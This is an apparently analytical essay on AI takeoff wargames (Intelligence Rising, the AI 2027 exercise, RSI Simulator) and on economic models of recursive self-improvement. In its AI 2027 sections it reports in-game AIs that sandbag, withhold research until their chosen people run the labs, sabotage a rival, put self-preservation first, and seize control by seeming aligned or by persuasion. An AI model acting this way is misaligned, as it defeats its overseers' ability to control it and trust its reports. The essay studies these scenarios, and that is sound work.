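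This is a reasonable way to represent the fast takeoff in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where the outcome depends on preparations made beforehand. It is less suited to a takeoff that lasts a year or more, during which governments might have time to shut down data centres, negotiate a limit or share access to the leading system, and companies might find and correct problems in early versions. In Intelligence Rising none of this can happen after deployment, because there is no next turn.

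The all-or-nothing ending also affects how rivals behave. In quite a few games, the second-place team or alliance attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the last level, and hastily drafted agreements often broke down in the closing minutes. This made Gruetzemacher and colleagues more worried about war between states, and they argue that a state might see a rival's transformative AI as a threat to its existence. The rules make that threat certain, since a rival's success ends the game. A real government would have to judge whether it could still catch up or bargain afterwards, and might hold back if it thought it could.

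TIME points out that the game's rules reflect its makers' belief that extremely powerful AI will come within a few years and is very likely to be dangerous. Gruetzemacher, who moderated the session in Paris, hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". A narrated catastrophe can give players that sense, but because the facilitator supplies it, it is not evidence of how likely a real catastrophe is.

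### Forty-three games in the facilitators' memory

The 2025 study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. One or more of Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher facilitated each game. Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form about the main events after each game, but they did so for only 17. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any games, gave each facilitator a document with their own completed forms to refresh their memory.

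The three then separately answered the same questions: what decision-makers needed to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours recurred, and how running the games had changed their views. Saeri led a session in which they put their answers on virtual sticky notes and grouped them into themes. The results are therefore experts' structured recollections, and most give frequency as "often", "usually" or "in quite a few games", without a count.

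The facilitators also designed the game, decided what happened in it and wrote the paper. They acknowledge this and the ways it could have biased them, such as by leading them to push stories in particular directions. They also discussed their games regularly, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than if they had formed their views separately.

The players were also unusual. At least 39 games included people working in or training for AI development or governance, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. The facilitators thought the players' knowledge made their moves more realistic, but players who have read about AI races for years may also expect the game to become one.

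### Ties on the final turn

Often, more than one team reaches the last level on the final turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this "winners take all rather than winner takes all". The result seems to go against Ord's argument that recursive self-improvement would widen a leader's advantage.

Some of the causes of close finishes in the game could also produce them in real races. A team may publish a breakthrough that lets several companies start building the final system at once, or the facilitator may announce that someone other than the teams has discovered it. Teams also steal research, and in one recurring pattern, one alliance leads in cyber power and the other in AI until a theft during the last round of results brings them level. Real laboratories publish some of their methods and have research stolen too.

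However, the two-year turn would produce ties even without shared knowledge. Suppose two teams work independently, each has a two-in-three chance of finishing in any given turn, and the game ends as soon as either finishes. Both then finish on the same turn in half of all games. If the designer shortens the turns but keeps each team's chance of finishing within two years the same, the share of ties falls to 27% with one-year turns and about 2% with one-month turns.

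The end condition also excludes cases that would count against a tie. If one team reaches the last level and the other would have got there a turn later, the game ends before anyone can record the two-year gap. The facilitators' record can therefore contain sole winners and ties, but no close seconds. Without counts of how often each cause applied, the study can't show how many ties would remain if turns were shorter.

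The number of teams that tie matters because each extra team means another safety roll. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe (an invented figure), the chance of a good result is 70% with one winner, 49% with two and 34% with three. A turn length that produces too many ties would therefore make the game too pessimistic.

A facilitator could separate the teams without adding turns by using each team's number of successes to decide when it finishes. For example, if the final project needs four successes, a team that rolls eight could finish after 12 months and a team that rolls exactly four after 24, which would give the first team a year to act alone. This suggestion follows from the dice rule, but the published material contains nothing like it.

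### Nobody waits

No team in the facilitators' games delayed deploying a transformative system because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option to delay in almost every game. Many of the players knew about AI safety and had argued for it in character, and at least one team advocated for safety in almost every game.

The finding suggests that knowing about the risk is not enough to make people hold back when rivals are close behind. It is not necessarily a forecast that companies will deploy whatever they build, because it also has an explanation within the game. A team on its last turn gains nothing by waiting, whereas a chief executive who postponed a launch would still have a company the following month. Safe deployment is also a way to win the game, and an unsafe system harms nobody outside the room.

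Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that pausing development before AGI or CAIS often led to better outcomes because it left time to verify safety, although they suspect that such caution is less realistic. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, defections were common. Players sometimes stopped before the last level, but none who had a finished system held it back. An organiser could test how much the game's ending explains this by hiding the number of turns or guaranteeing an extra turn to any team that waits.

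### A pace faster than the designers believed

The designers set AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, the dates by which they thought an advance was as likely as not. They wanted players to conclude that progress might be faster than the players had expected. The faster pace also made role-play more practical. If transformative AI arrived within ten or fifteen years, players could still deal with familiar governments and companies, whereas nobody could realistically role-play the politics of 2050 or 2100.

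In 2020, Avin and colleagues listed the fast timeline among the game's limitations. They said they stressed this limitation in the discussion after every game, and that experts disagreed widely about when transformative AI would arrive. They also defended the fast timeline as more dramatic, and as useful preparation in case transformative AI did arrive within decades.

By 2025 they had concluded, to their chagrin, that the faster pace was "surprisingly more accurate" than the one they had believed in. They judged the 2020 tree a reasonable approximation of progress up to 2024. They had not predicted ChatGPT specifically, but the game did include an explosion in the popularity of AI products.

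This is a point in favour of the game, and designers can rarely compare a technology tree with several years of real events. But the match supports the lower part of the tree much more than the top, since nobody had built a fourth-level system by 2024. The designers also judged the match themselves, after the fact. A good match over the first turns doesn't test the feedback loop either, because growth rules with and without feedback give similar results early on, so players could see the right technology at the right time even if the talent rule were wrong.

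The rise of OpenAI, Anthropic and others as serious competitors to DeepMind after 2019 tests the talent rule more directly. If success reliably attracts researchers and researchers bring more success, DeepMind's advantage that year should have grown. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that the new competition challenges a pure winner-takes-all view, but maintain that top researchers still prefer the leading laboratories, other things being equal. They now regard computing power as the main force concentrating AI development, and note that OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on much larger partners to supply it.

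### What the game leaves out, and what has changed since 2023

The first limitation the study discusses is the game's treatment of these newer companies. The game focuses on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and a start-up can appear only as a shock event introduced by the facilitator, even though small companies have led much of the most innovative work. This affects how the game represents acceleration, because a growth rule that rewards an early lead in talent will usually keep the same companies in front. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also say that the game handles open-source AI poorly. They call for narrower games about particular risks, and for games by other teams elsewhere in the world, so that people can compare the results.

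The largest rule change came in 2023, when the designers added a "Policy Tree" based on research into how governments might regulate the most advanced AI. The study excludes every game that used the tree, so its finding that governments struggle to think of effective policies applies to the version where they had to invent policies themselves.

The designers have also added a rule for computing power, at a participant's request. Chips had become a major source of conflict, and were the main reason for Chinese action against Taiwan in about a third of the most recent games in the study. Counting computing power separately could change the feedback loop considerably, because if a paper adds researchers but no chips, chips become a bottleneck, and a blockade can slow a team that has plenty of talent.

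The teams have also been updated. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, from March 2025, mentions OpenAI and DeepSeek among the companies, with Google as a possible addition for larger groups. A game takes four to five hours, or about three in a shortened version, and Gruetzemacher said that attempts to shorten it further had failed. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that manages the game, now uses a web application to run more workshops. Modeling Cooperation's *Modeling AI Competition Dynamics for Better Governance* describes plans to maintain and extend that software.

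The length of a turn may have changed too. An hour into the Paris session, the story had reached 2026, and it ended in 2027. Two-year turns would have left room for one more round at most, so either the game ended unusually early or the moderator used shorter turns than those in the study.

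## The AI 2027 exercise: capabilities that follow a forecast

In Intelligence Rising, the intelligence explosion happens in the facilitator's closing story, whereas the exercise based on *AI 2027* begins shortly before one and has people play through it. AI progress follows a forecast, so the players don't have to cause the explosion and the facilitator doesn't have to calculate it.

The nonprofit AI Futures Project published the forecast *AI 2027* in April 2025. The forecast follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over more and more of its AI research. The story has two endings, a slowdown and a race. In the race ending, OpenBrain reaches artificial superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) in December 2027.

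### Starting in April 2027

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Play begins in April 2027 of the scenario. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding for AI research better than the best human, faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. China has stolen the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and runs its own version. (In the published story, the stolen model is the previous one, so the exercise seems to open with a closer race.)

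The designers chose this moment because it is the last in their story that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They doubt that governments will intervene in a major way before a company has automated research engineering, or that any company's security will soon be good enough to keep China out. After April 2027 they expect major governments to consider extreme moves, and the players take over from there.

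In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a session run by a facilitator from the AI 2027 team. About a dozen people took part, in roles that included the US President, his chief of staff, and a single representative of the whole AI safety community. Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at training its own successors. The participants pursued their characters' goals and drew on their own experience in fields such as AI and national security.

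The scenario goes from the opening position to superintelligence in eight months, or just under three rounds if each round covers three months. A turn of Intelligence Rising covers two years, so all eight months would fit within one turn.

### Twelve years of research in one round

The scenario's pace depends on the progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including waiting for experiments to finish, so it can be far lower than the speedup on any one task. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project equates this workforce to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times faster. The multiplier is only 4 because other parts of the research become bottlenecks and extra coding labour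 helps less and less.

The amount of progress in a round is its length times the multiplier. The dates and multipliers below come from the scenario. The other columns are calculated for a three-month round with a constant multiplier.

| Scenario date | Progress multiplier | Unassisted algorithmic progress in three months | Overall AI progress in three months, at the normal pace |
|---|---|---|---|
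| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 4.5 months | 3.75 months |
| January 2027 | 3 | 9 months | 6 months |
| March 2027 | 4 | 1 year | 7.5 months |
| June 2027 | 10 | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |
| August 2027 | 25 | 6.25 years | 3.25 years |
| September 2027 | 50 | 12.5 years | 6.4 years |

The last two columns differ because the multiplier applies only to algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into capable AI. In the scenario, about half of normal AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. A tenfold speedup in algorithms therefore makes overall AI progress only about five times faster. A facilitator who tells players that "twelve years of AI progress" happened in a round with a multiplier of 50 is giving nearly double the scenario's figure.

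The multiplier also changes within each three-month round. Suppose it rises by a steady percentage each month between the scenario's dates. The round from March to June then contains about 1.6 years of unassisted algorithmic progress, and the round from June to September about 5.7 years. If the facilitator instead applied a single multiplier to the whole second round, the players would get 2.5 years using the starting value or 12.5 using the final one. This choice changes the amount of progress in the session's most important round by a factor of five.

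A year of research also doesn't produce a fixed gain in capability. *AI 2027* gives an example in which the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been halving every year, and the multiplier suddenly rises to 100. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress ran into diminishing returns and physical limits. That would take 18 to 37 days, and the rest of a three-month round would add little. "Twelve years" means what human researchers would have achieved in the next twelve years, with the easier discoveries already made.

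### Where the multipliers come from

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the later part of the story. It divides the takeoff into four milestones. For each one, it estimates the multiplier that AI at that level would provide and how long human researchers would need to reach the next milestone without AI help, using a fixed supply of chips.

A superhuman coder has a multiplier of 5. Humans alone would then need about four years to build a superhuman AI researcher, unless the coder is already one, which the forecast considers 15% likely. The superhuman researcher has a multiplier of 25, and humans alone would need another 19 years to build one vastly better than any person. That AI has a multiplier of 250, and humans alone would need another 95 years to build artificial superintelligence. Superintelligence has a multiplier of 2,000, enough to fit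 500 years of unassisted work into one round.

Each step requires roughly five times as much work as the one before, but research becomes five times faster at the second step and another ten times faster at the third. These effects roughly cancel out, so in the median projection every step takes four or five months of calendar time. The forecast thus gives numbers for the effort and the difficulty in Bostrom's formula.

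The forecast contains a feedback loop, since Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation raises the multiplier as AI improves. But that loop ran before play began, and the facilitator uses its results as a schedule. Progress in the exercise is therefore scripted, even though its story is about recursive self-improvement.

### What the players can change

The AI Futures Project has not published a detailed rulebook. When it advertised for help in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a would-be developer asked for a write-up and complained of "precious little mechanical information". Readers have to infer from descriptions of the sessions which parts are scripted and which the players choose.

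The script sets the default pace of AI progress and the opening position, which includes the first theft of model weights. Players shape the politics by negotiating, attacking, stealing, and deciding which AI systems to trust and deploy. Some of these decisions can also change the pace of AI progress.

Changes in computing power can alter the pace of AI progress. In one session, conventional missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's supply of AI chips. Taiwan then became even more important, because a month of its chip production was now larger relative to the remaining supply. In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, has about half as much computing power as OpenBrain and progresses about half as fast, mainly for that reason. A facilitator might therefore reasonably halve the pace of a company that lost half its chips, although this rule is not part of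 the published exercise.

Players can also agree to stop AI development. One player took part in two variants of the exercise. In the first, the American government was far more worried about AI and more competent than the designers expect. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. This resembled Plan A, a proposal by Kokotajlo and co-authors for delaying superintelligence, which Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* calls "a policy pathway". In the second variant, China had the worried and competent government, and the AIs won easily. The player thought this happened because the Americans were ahead and unwilling to deal, while China had nothing to offer them and only about nine months to find something. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. One session of each variant can't settle who was right, but together they show that players with enough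 leverage can override the schedule.

The multiplier helps explain why the leverage is unequal. In August 2027, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 25 and DeepCent has one of 10. If OpenBrain alone paused for a month, DeepCent would make ten months of progress at its own pace without AI, whereas OpenBrain would make 25 months of progress if DeepCent alone paused. Pausing first is therefore riskier for the follower, and the risk grows every round.

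The AI can break the schedule by refusing to advance capabilities. In one session, all the AIs were misaligned, meaning that they had goals their developers did not intend, and they declined to set off an intelligence explosion because they doubted they could control the resulting superintelligences. In another, the American AI stopped working on capabilities until people it trusted were in charge of the AI laboratories, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. Recursive self-improvement needs the cooperation of the AI doing the research. A facilitator's growth formula would normally leave that out, but the AI 2027 exercise includes it because a person plays the AI.

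The facilitator decides how much any of these choices slows or speeds the AI. A participant in one of the project's wargames, commenting on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, wanted accurate responses to players' creative strategies and felt that the game master's need to improvise quickly limited the simulation. Intelligence Rising reduced this problem by writing rules. In the AI 2027 exercise, the schedule keeps the technology consistent between sessions, at least until someone interferes with it, after which two facilitators might judge the effects of the same missile strike differently.

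### An explosion that arrives on schedule

The script guarantees that participants experience the intelligence explosion. If the game computed progress from players' investments, as RSI Simulator does, a cautious or unlucky group could play for four hours without reaching it, and would miss the chance to practise making decisions under extreme time pressure. The script also avoids the problem that small errors in steep growth rules can have large effects.

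The drawback is that the exercise takes the likelihood and speed of the explosion as given. Players can't learn from a session whether AI research will in fact accelerate like this, because the facilitator's notes specify in advance that it does. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who helped write the script, are very unsure about this themselves. Even assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, their 80% interval for superintelligence stretches from June 2027 to some time after 2100. For the last step, their interval for the time humans would need runs from 2.4 years to a million years. They warn that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

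*AI 2027* itself gives a narrower range, saying that the events of 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster than in its story. Even this range would produce very different games. At five times slower, the eight months from April to December become 40, or more than 13 three-month rounds. A four-hour session has room for at most eight half-hour rounds, so it would end with superintelligence still over a year away, and its main subject might be unemployment or an election. At five times faster, the whole takeoff lasts about seven weeks and would happen between the players' first and second decisions.

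One remedy would be to roll dice for the pace, as the exercise already does for the AI's values. The facilitator could prepare slow, standard and fast schedules, roll for one before play, and keep the result secret. Some groups would then be disappointed to have prepared for an intelligence explosion that never came during the session, but governments may find themselves in the same position.

The scenario's dates are a smaller problem. Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put real events at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, which would bring full automation of coding in 2028 if it continued. An organiser can account for that by changing the exercise's starting date. The same change accounts for much of the revision in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which moved full automation of coding back by three to five years, in significant part because it assumed smaller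 speedups before that point. The exercise opens after those speedups have occurred. Progress so far is therefore good evidence about when the opening position might arrive, but much weaker evidence about the eight months that participants play.

### Dice for the AI's values

Before the game starts, the person playing the AI rolls dice to determine its values, which can be human-friendly, misaligned or a mixture. The roll represents the view, held by Adler and the AI 2027 team, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. Adler rolled an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own preservation over what was right for humanity.

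The other players may not know the result, so they have to judge the AI by its behaviour. In one session the American AI was on humanity's side, but whenever its developers tried to draw out its abilities, it announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately holding back. The other Western players were horrified and thought it was misaligned. After the game, the person playing the AI explained that it had been ensuring a smooth transition.

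The safety check in Intelligence Rising comes at the end, so players can spend the game trying to improve their odds. The AI 2027 exercise sets the result at the start, and players have to react to it without being able to see it. That suits a story in which a company has already trained its AI and is unsure how it turned out. It also means a single roll can decide most of what follows.

Zvi Mowshowitz describes such a case in *AI #92* (2024). He played the exercise at a conference in November 2024, in a version that set the takeoff in 2026. He played Sam Altman of OpenAI until he lost a die roll that settled a power struggle over a combined American project, and then he played Elon Musk. The game ended well, but he thought this was only because a die roll had given the AIs something close to true morality. He considered misalignment a far more likely result of ordinary efforts to avoid it.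 The players agreed on a pause near the end, but it wasn't rigid enough to work, and he expected that misaligned AIs would have prevented a stricter one.

A good ending is therefore weak evidence of good decisions. Suppose the dice give the AI safe values 30% of the time, and reckless play ends well exactly when they do. If two groups both play recklessly, there is a 51% chance that at least one of them gets a good ending and concludes that its policy worked. A facilitator can guard against this by revealing the roll in the discussion afterwards and asking what would have happened with a different one.

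### A person in the role of a superintelligence

"I'm not actually a superintelligence," Adler points out. He thought all his plans were probably worse than what a real one could devise, and the AI he was playing should have become smarter than him fairly quickly.

In the scenario, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of its latest AI by September 2027, each thinking about 50 times faster than a human. Over a three-month round, each copy has 12.5 years of thinking time, and together they have 3.75 million years. The person playing the AI has to represent all of this in half an hour, while the person playing the President has the same half hour to represent only three months of one human's experience.

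The problem is smaller in the first round or two, when the AI is superhuman at coding and machine learning but not at everything. The AI may not need superhuman plans later on either, because it can take over by being useful, which anyone can role-play. In Mowshowitz's game, the players were drawn to hand decisions to the AIs because each expected rivals to do so and win. The AIs only had to seem helpful and aligned. Mowshowitz came away thinking that the pull towards trusting the AIs, and accepting ruin if they were misaligned, was even stronger than he had realised.

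When a person plays the misaligned AI, a session where humanity loses control should worry people more than a session where it keeps control should reassure them. If the person outmanoeuvres everyone else, a real superintelligence in the same position could presumably do at least as well. The players learn little if the person loses, since a better planner might have won.

This argument holds only if the facilitator is realistic about what the AI can do. A player can announce that the AI persuades the President of something, even if the player couldn't do it at the table, and the facilitator has to decide whether it works. Mowshowitz found that assumptions about when abilities such as superhuman persuasion emerge had a big effect on his game. The player who took part in the two pause variants thought an AI could effectively take over by persuasion early on, before its persuasive ability was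 superhuman, but wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercises. If the facilitator is too generous, an AI victory reflects only the facilitator's beliefs about persuasion.

The project's description of the exercise doesn't address Adler's objection. Players and readers have suggested replacing the lone player with something more capable. One idea, in the comments on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, is to let an online crowd play the AI, so that it can do far more at once than any human player. A reader of Mowshowitz's account thought that not having AIs play the AIs was a missed opportunity. Either change would let the AI manage more plans and conversations in half an hour, but the facilitator would still have to rule on what a superintelligence could achieve, because the AI's player still wouldn't be one.

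### More than thirty sessions

The AI Futures Project reports over 30 runs of the exercise, with participants including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Most runs end with the development of superintelligence, so play covers the intelligence explosion but often little of what follows. This makes the exercise less useful for exploring how people might live with superintelligence.

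Every session includes cyberattacks. Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few sessions have escalated to a third world war. Governments sometimes fail to react and cede power to the leading company. The AI follows human intentions in some sessions and is misaligned in others, as expected when dice determine its alignment. The project gives no counts, so this list shows the range of outcomes but not how common each one is. Mowshowitz had heard that the one group with members somewhat like national security professionals had a rather hopeful game in key ways, and he wanted to know whether that would happen again.

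About 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people also informed *AI 2027* before its publication, and the scenario now sets the pace of the games. A new session that unfolds much as the story does is not independent support for it, because the participants start from its opening position and play at its speed, with a facilitator from the team that wrote it. Sessions that depart from the story are more informative. For example, the AIs that refused to build their successors raised a possibility that could not be inferred from the multipliers alone.

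The AI 2027 team would like far more people to play. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, it looked for a developer to build a version that might eventually reach millions, with language models playing the other characters so that no facilitator would be needed. The team expected this version to look and feel very different from the conference-room version. Software would also have to replace the facilitator's improvised rulings.

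Contrary Research has tried something similar in a separate game set in a world inspired by *AI 2027*. Five teams submit their decisions in private each round, and an AI game master processes them together and narrates the results. The outcome is supposed to depend on strategy, negotiation and reading the other teams correctly. Playing without dice makes the contest fairer, but it gives up the exercise's simplest way of representing a company that doesn't know its AI's goals.

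## RSI Simulator: self-improvement computed from an economic model

Paradigm's *RSI Simulator*, a 2026 web game, sets the pace of AI progress with an economic model that responds to how the player spends. The AI 2027 exercise instead uses a forecast that its designers made beforehand. *RSI Simulator* has one player and no facilitator, so it isn't a tabletop exercise, but it calculates the feedback that tabletop games usually script or simplify.

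The player runs an AI laboratory that starts from nothing and invests labour, data and compute (computing power) in research until progress can keep accelerating by itself. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) describes the game as "Cookie Clicker, but for the singularity" in issue 469 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, referring to a browser game about making a number go up. He warns that it is hard to balance researchers against compute and decide how and when to license data. Paradigm, an investment firm, lists the game among the puzzles on its website, where 281 players have made 771 attempts to reach AGI as early as possible.

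### When progress sustains itself

The game draws mainly on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if a laboratory stopped adding researchers and chips, and they call such acceleration self-sustaining. This is a weaker condition than an "intelligence explosion", which they define as capability becoming infinite in finite time.

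The economic model tracks two quantities, algorithmic efficiency and capability. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a laboratory needs to train an AI of a given quality, so it doubles when the laboratory needs half as much. Capability is what the AI can do, and it depends on both algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find better algorithms.

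The strength of each link in this loop is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, 1% more of the input gives 0.5% more output. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration uses three of them:

a + b × c > 1

Here a is the direct effect of existing efficiency on the rate at which researchers find further improvements, b is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. The left-hand side is the exponent p of the simple growth rule, in which doubling times get shorter only if p is greater than 1.

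Suppose, using invented numbers, that two laboratories have fixed staff and chips, and that each takes 12 months to double its efficiency for the first time. At both, a is 0.4 and c is 0.8. At the first laboratory, AI is a moderately useful researcher and b is 0.5, so the total is 0.8. At the second, b is 1, so the total is 1.2.

| Doubling of efficiency | Total of 0.8 | Total of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
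| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 13.8 months | 10.4 months |
| Third | 15.8 months | 9.1 months |
| Fourth | 18.2 months | 7.9 months |
| Fifth | 20.9 months | 6.9 months |

AI speeds up research at both laboratories, but progress is accelerating only at the second. Its first five doublings take just under four years, and if the elasticities never changed, all later doublings would happen within the next four years.

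Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration either. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling its efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. But some of them will duplicate each other's work, and the remaining ideas will be harder to find. Ord gives the standard equation for this case, in which the exponent is 1 + λ − β. Here λ is the elasticity of discovery to the number of researchers working at once, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.8 (again invented), the exponent is 0.8, and progress slows even in a fully automated laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues cite such diminishing returns as an objection to Good's argument.

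Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses the same two effects to determine whether progress accelerates after AI takes over the research. It adds a third factor, the distance to the limits of software efficiency, and progress slows as software approaches those limits.

### Weak links

The first lesson Paradigm draws from the game is that "weak links dominate". Researchers, compute and data are complementary, so each is worth less when another is scarce. A laboratory could build an AI that is better at research than any human and still make slow progress because it lacked chips for experiments or data for training.

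Cunningham and colleagues list several possible weak links. Human labour could be one if AI lacks research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing. Compute could also run short for training new models, for running the AI researchers, or for their experiments. The paper cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, so if the number of AI researchers suddenly grew, they might soon have to wait for chips. One of the main disputes is whether better researchers could make up for fewer experiments. An attempt to measure this from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute was inconclusive.

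Compute can also hold back discoveries that a laboratory has already made, because some algorithms only pay off in large training runs. In an extreme version of this idea, with A for efficiency and T for training compute, capability is:

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10, raising A from 4 to 10 raises capability from 40 to 100, but raising A further to 40 adds nothing. If the laboratory then doubles its compute to 20, capability jumps to 400. Without the unused discoveries, doubling compute would have raised capability only to 200. Paradigm's game includes a model of this dependence on scale. A tabletop designer could use it to create a discontinuity that players cause themselves, since capability can stay flat for several turns and then quadruple when a data centre opens.

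Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this dependence may partly reflect researchers' incentives. Laboratories that expected their compute to keep growing had little reason to look for algorithms that work well without more of it. If their compute stopped growing, they might find such algorithms, and a chip shortage would then delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

### An explosion that stops

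Elasticities can change as AI improves, so acceleration that sustains itself now may not later. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others. It should help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

Suppose training a model takes two steps. The first uses 95 units of compute, which AI can reduce, and the second uses 5 units, which it can't. Each turn, AI divides the first step's compute by one plus the laboratory's current efficiency, so more efficient laboratories improve faster. The numbers and the rule are invented, but the paper also uses the case where the resources needed for two necessary processes add up.

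| Turn | Cost of the step AI can improve | Total cost | Efficiency | Growth in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 100 | 1 | |
| 1 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 times |
| 2 | 16.4 | 21.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 12.7 | 2.7 times |
| 4 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 19.2 | 1.5 times |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5.01 | 20 | 1.04 times |

For three turns this is an intelligence explosion, with growth speeding up each turn. But efficiency stops at 20, because nearly all the remaining cost is in the step that AI can't improve. A player who projected the third turn's growth forward would have expected about 93 by the fifth turn. Some steps also have a low limit of their own. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's full capacity can run at most twice as fast.

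A spurt of this kind lets a game include an explosion and continue afterwards. AI in the example is 20 times as efficient as at the start, which could completely change the balance between the players, but it's no longer improving by itself. The players have time to negotiate and something specific to negotiate over, since whoever halves the cost of the remaining step doubles efficiency again. The goal in RSI Simulator is self-sustaining acceleration, so spurts are more useful to designers whose games continue after that point. Paradigm thinks acceleration would probably stop long before the physical limits of intelligence if compute remains a bottleneck.

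The next spurt could come from the economy. More capable AI earns a company more revenue, which pays for chips and data that can remove the shortage that ended the previous spurt. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the loop inside the laboratory. A game could therefore alternate between weeks-long explosions and pauses that last as long as it takes to build a data centre, with most turns taking place during the pauses.

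An explosion could also stay narrow. The paper separates the capabilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that raise economic output, and describes the narrow ones as more likely to accelerate first. Companies might then have superhuman optimisers of software and mathematics while most of the economy changed slowly. To represent this, a game needs two research tracks, with only progress on the narrow one speeding up further research.

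### Settings chosen for teaching

Paradigm says the game uses the papers' economic models but is not meant as a realistic forecast, because its parameters are "calibrated for pedagogy rather than predictive accuracy". It built a separate explorer, covering all the models in the paper, for people who want to see how the results depend on those parameters.

The date when a player reaches AGI therefore doesn't indicate when a company might. The game can still teach how the inputs interact, though even this depends on the settings. A player who loses several times by buying too little compute will conclude that compute matters most, but with different elasticities, data might have mattered most.

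### Is the real loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to find out which side of the condition AI research is on today. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and the resources going into research both triple every year, so that research effort turns into efficiency one for one. They estimated the elasticity of capability to efficiency at 6.5 from the relationship between compute and scores. The threshold is therefore 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that one extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by 15%.

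Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Under the economic model, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. In a later survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. The paper considers that figure very likely to be too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, below the 15% required.

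Two of the co-authors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, called this calibration "very loose" in a 2026 note for METR. For example, the paper lists other estimates of how fast algorithms improve, from 2.5 times a year for the first stage of training at the largest scale to ten times a year for all stages together. With the other values unchanged, the lower figure raises the threshold to 18% a point, and the higher one reduces it to 7%, so 9% would exceed it. Faster growth in research inputs would push the threshold back up, and inputs may already be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

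Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Neither that figure nor AI's 26% share of the company's research in August is an elasticity, because neither measures how much more research a slightly better model makes possible. Anthropic also says it has not reached recursive self-improvement, but it uses that term only for an AI that designs and develops its own successor entirely by itself.

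More direct evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on 11 weeks of work with access to the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR found no convincing evidence of bottlenecks that would slow progress over the next year. Without human help, AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

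Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's wider range for the true speedup as 1.3 to 3 times. She also notes that Anthropic had set itself a threshold of two years of progress in one year, and reported in August that its models hadn't reached it.

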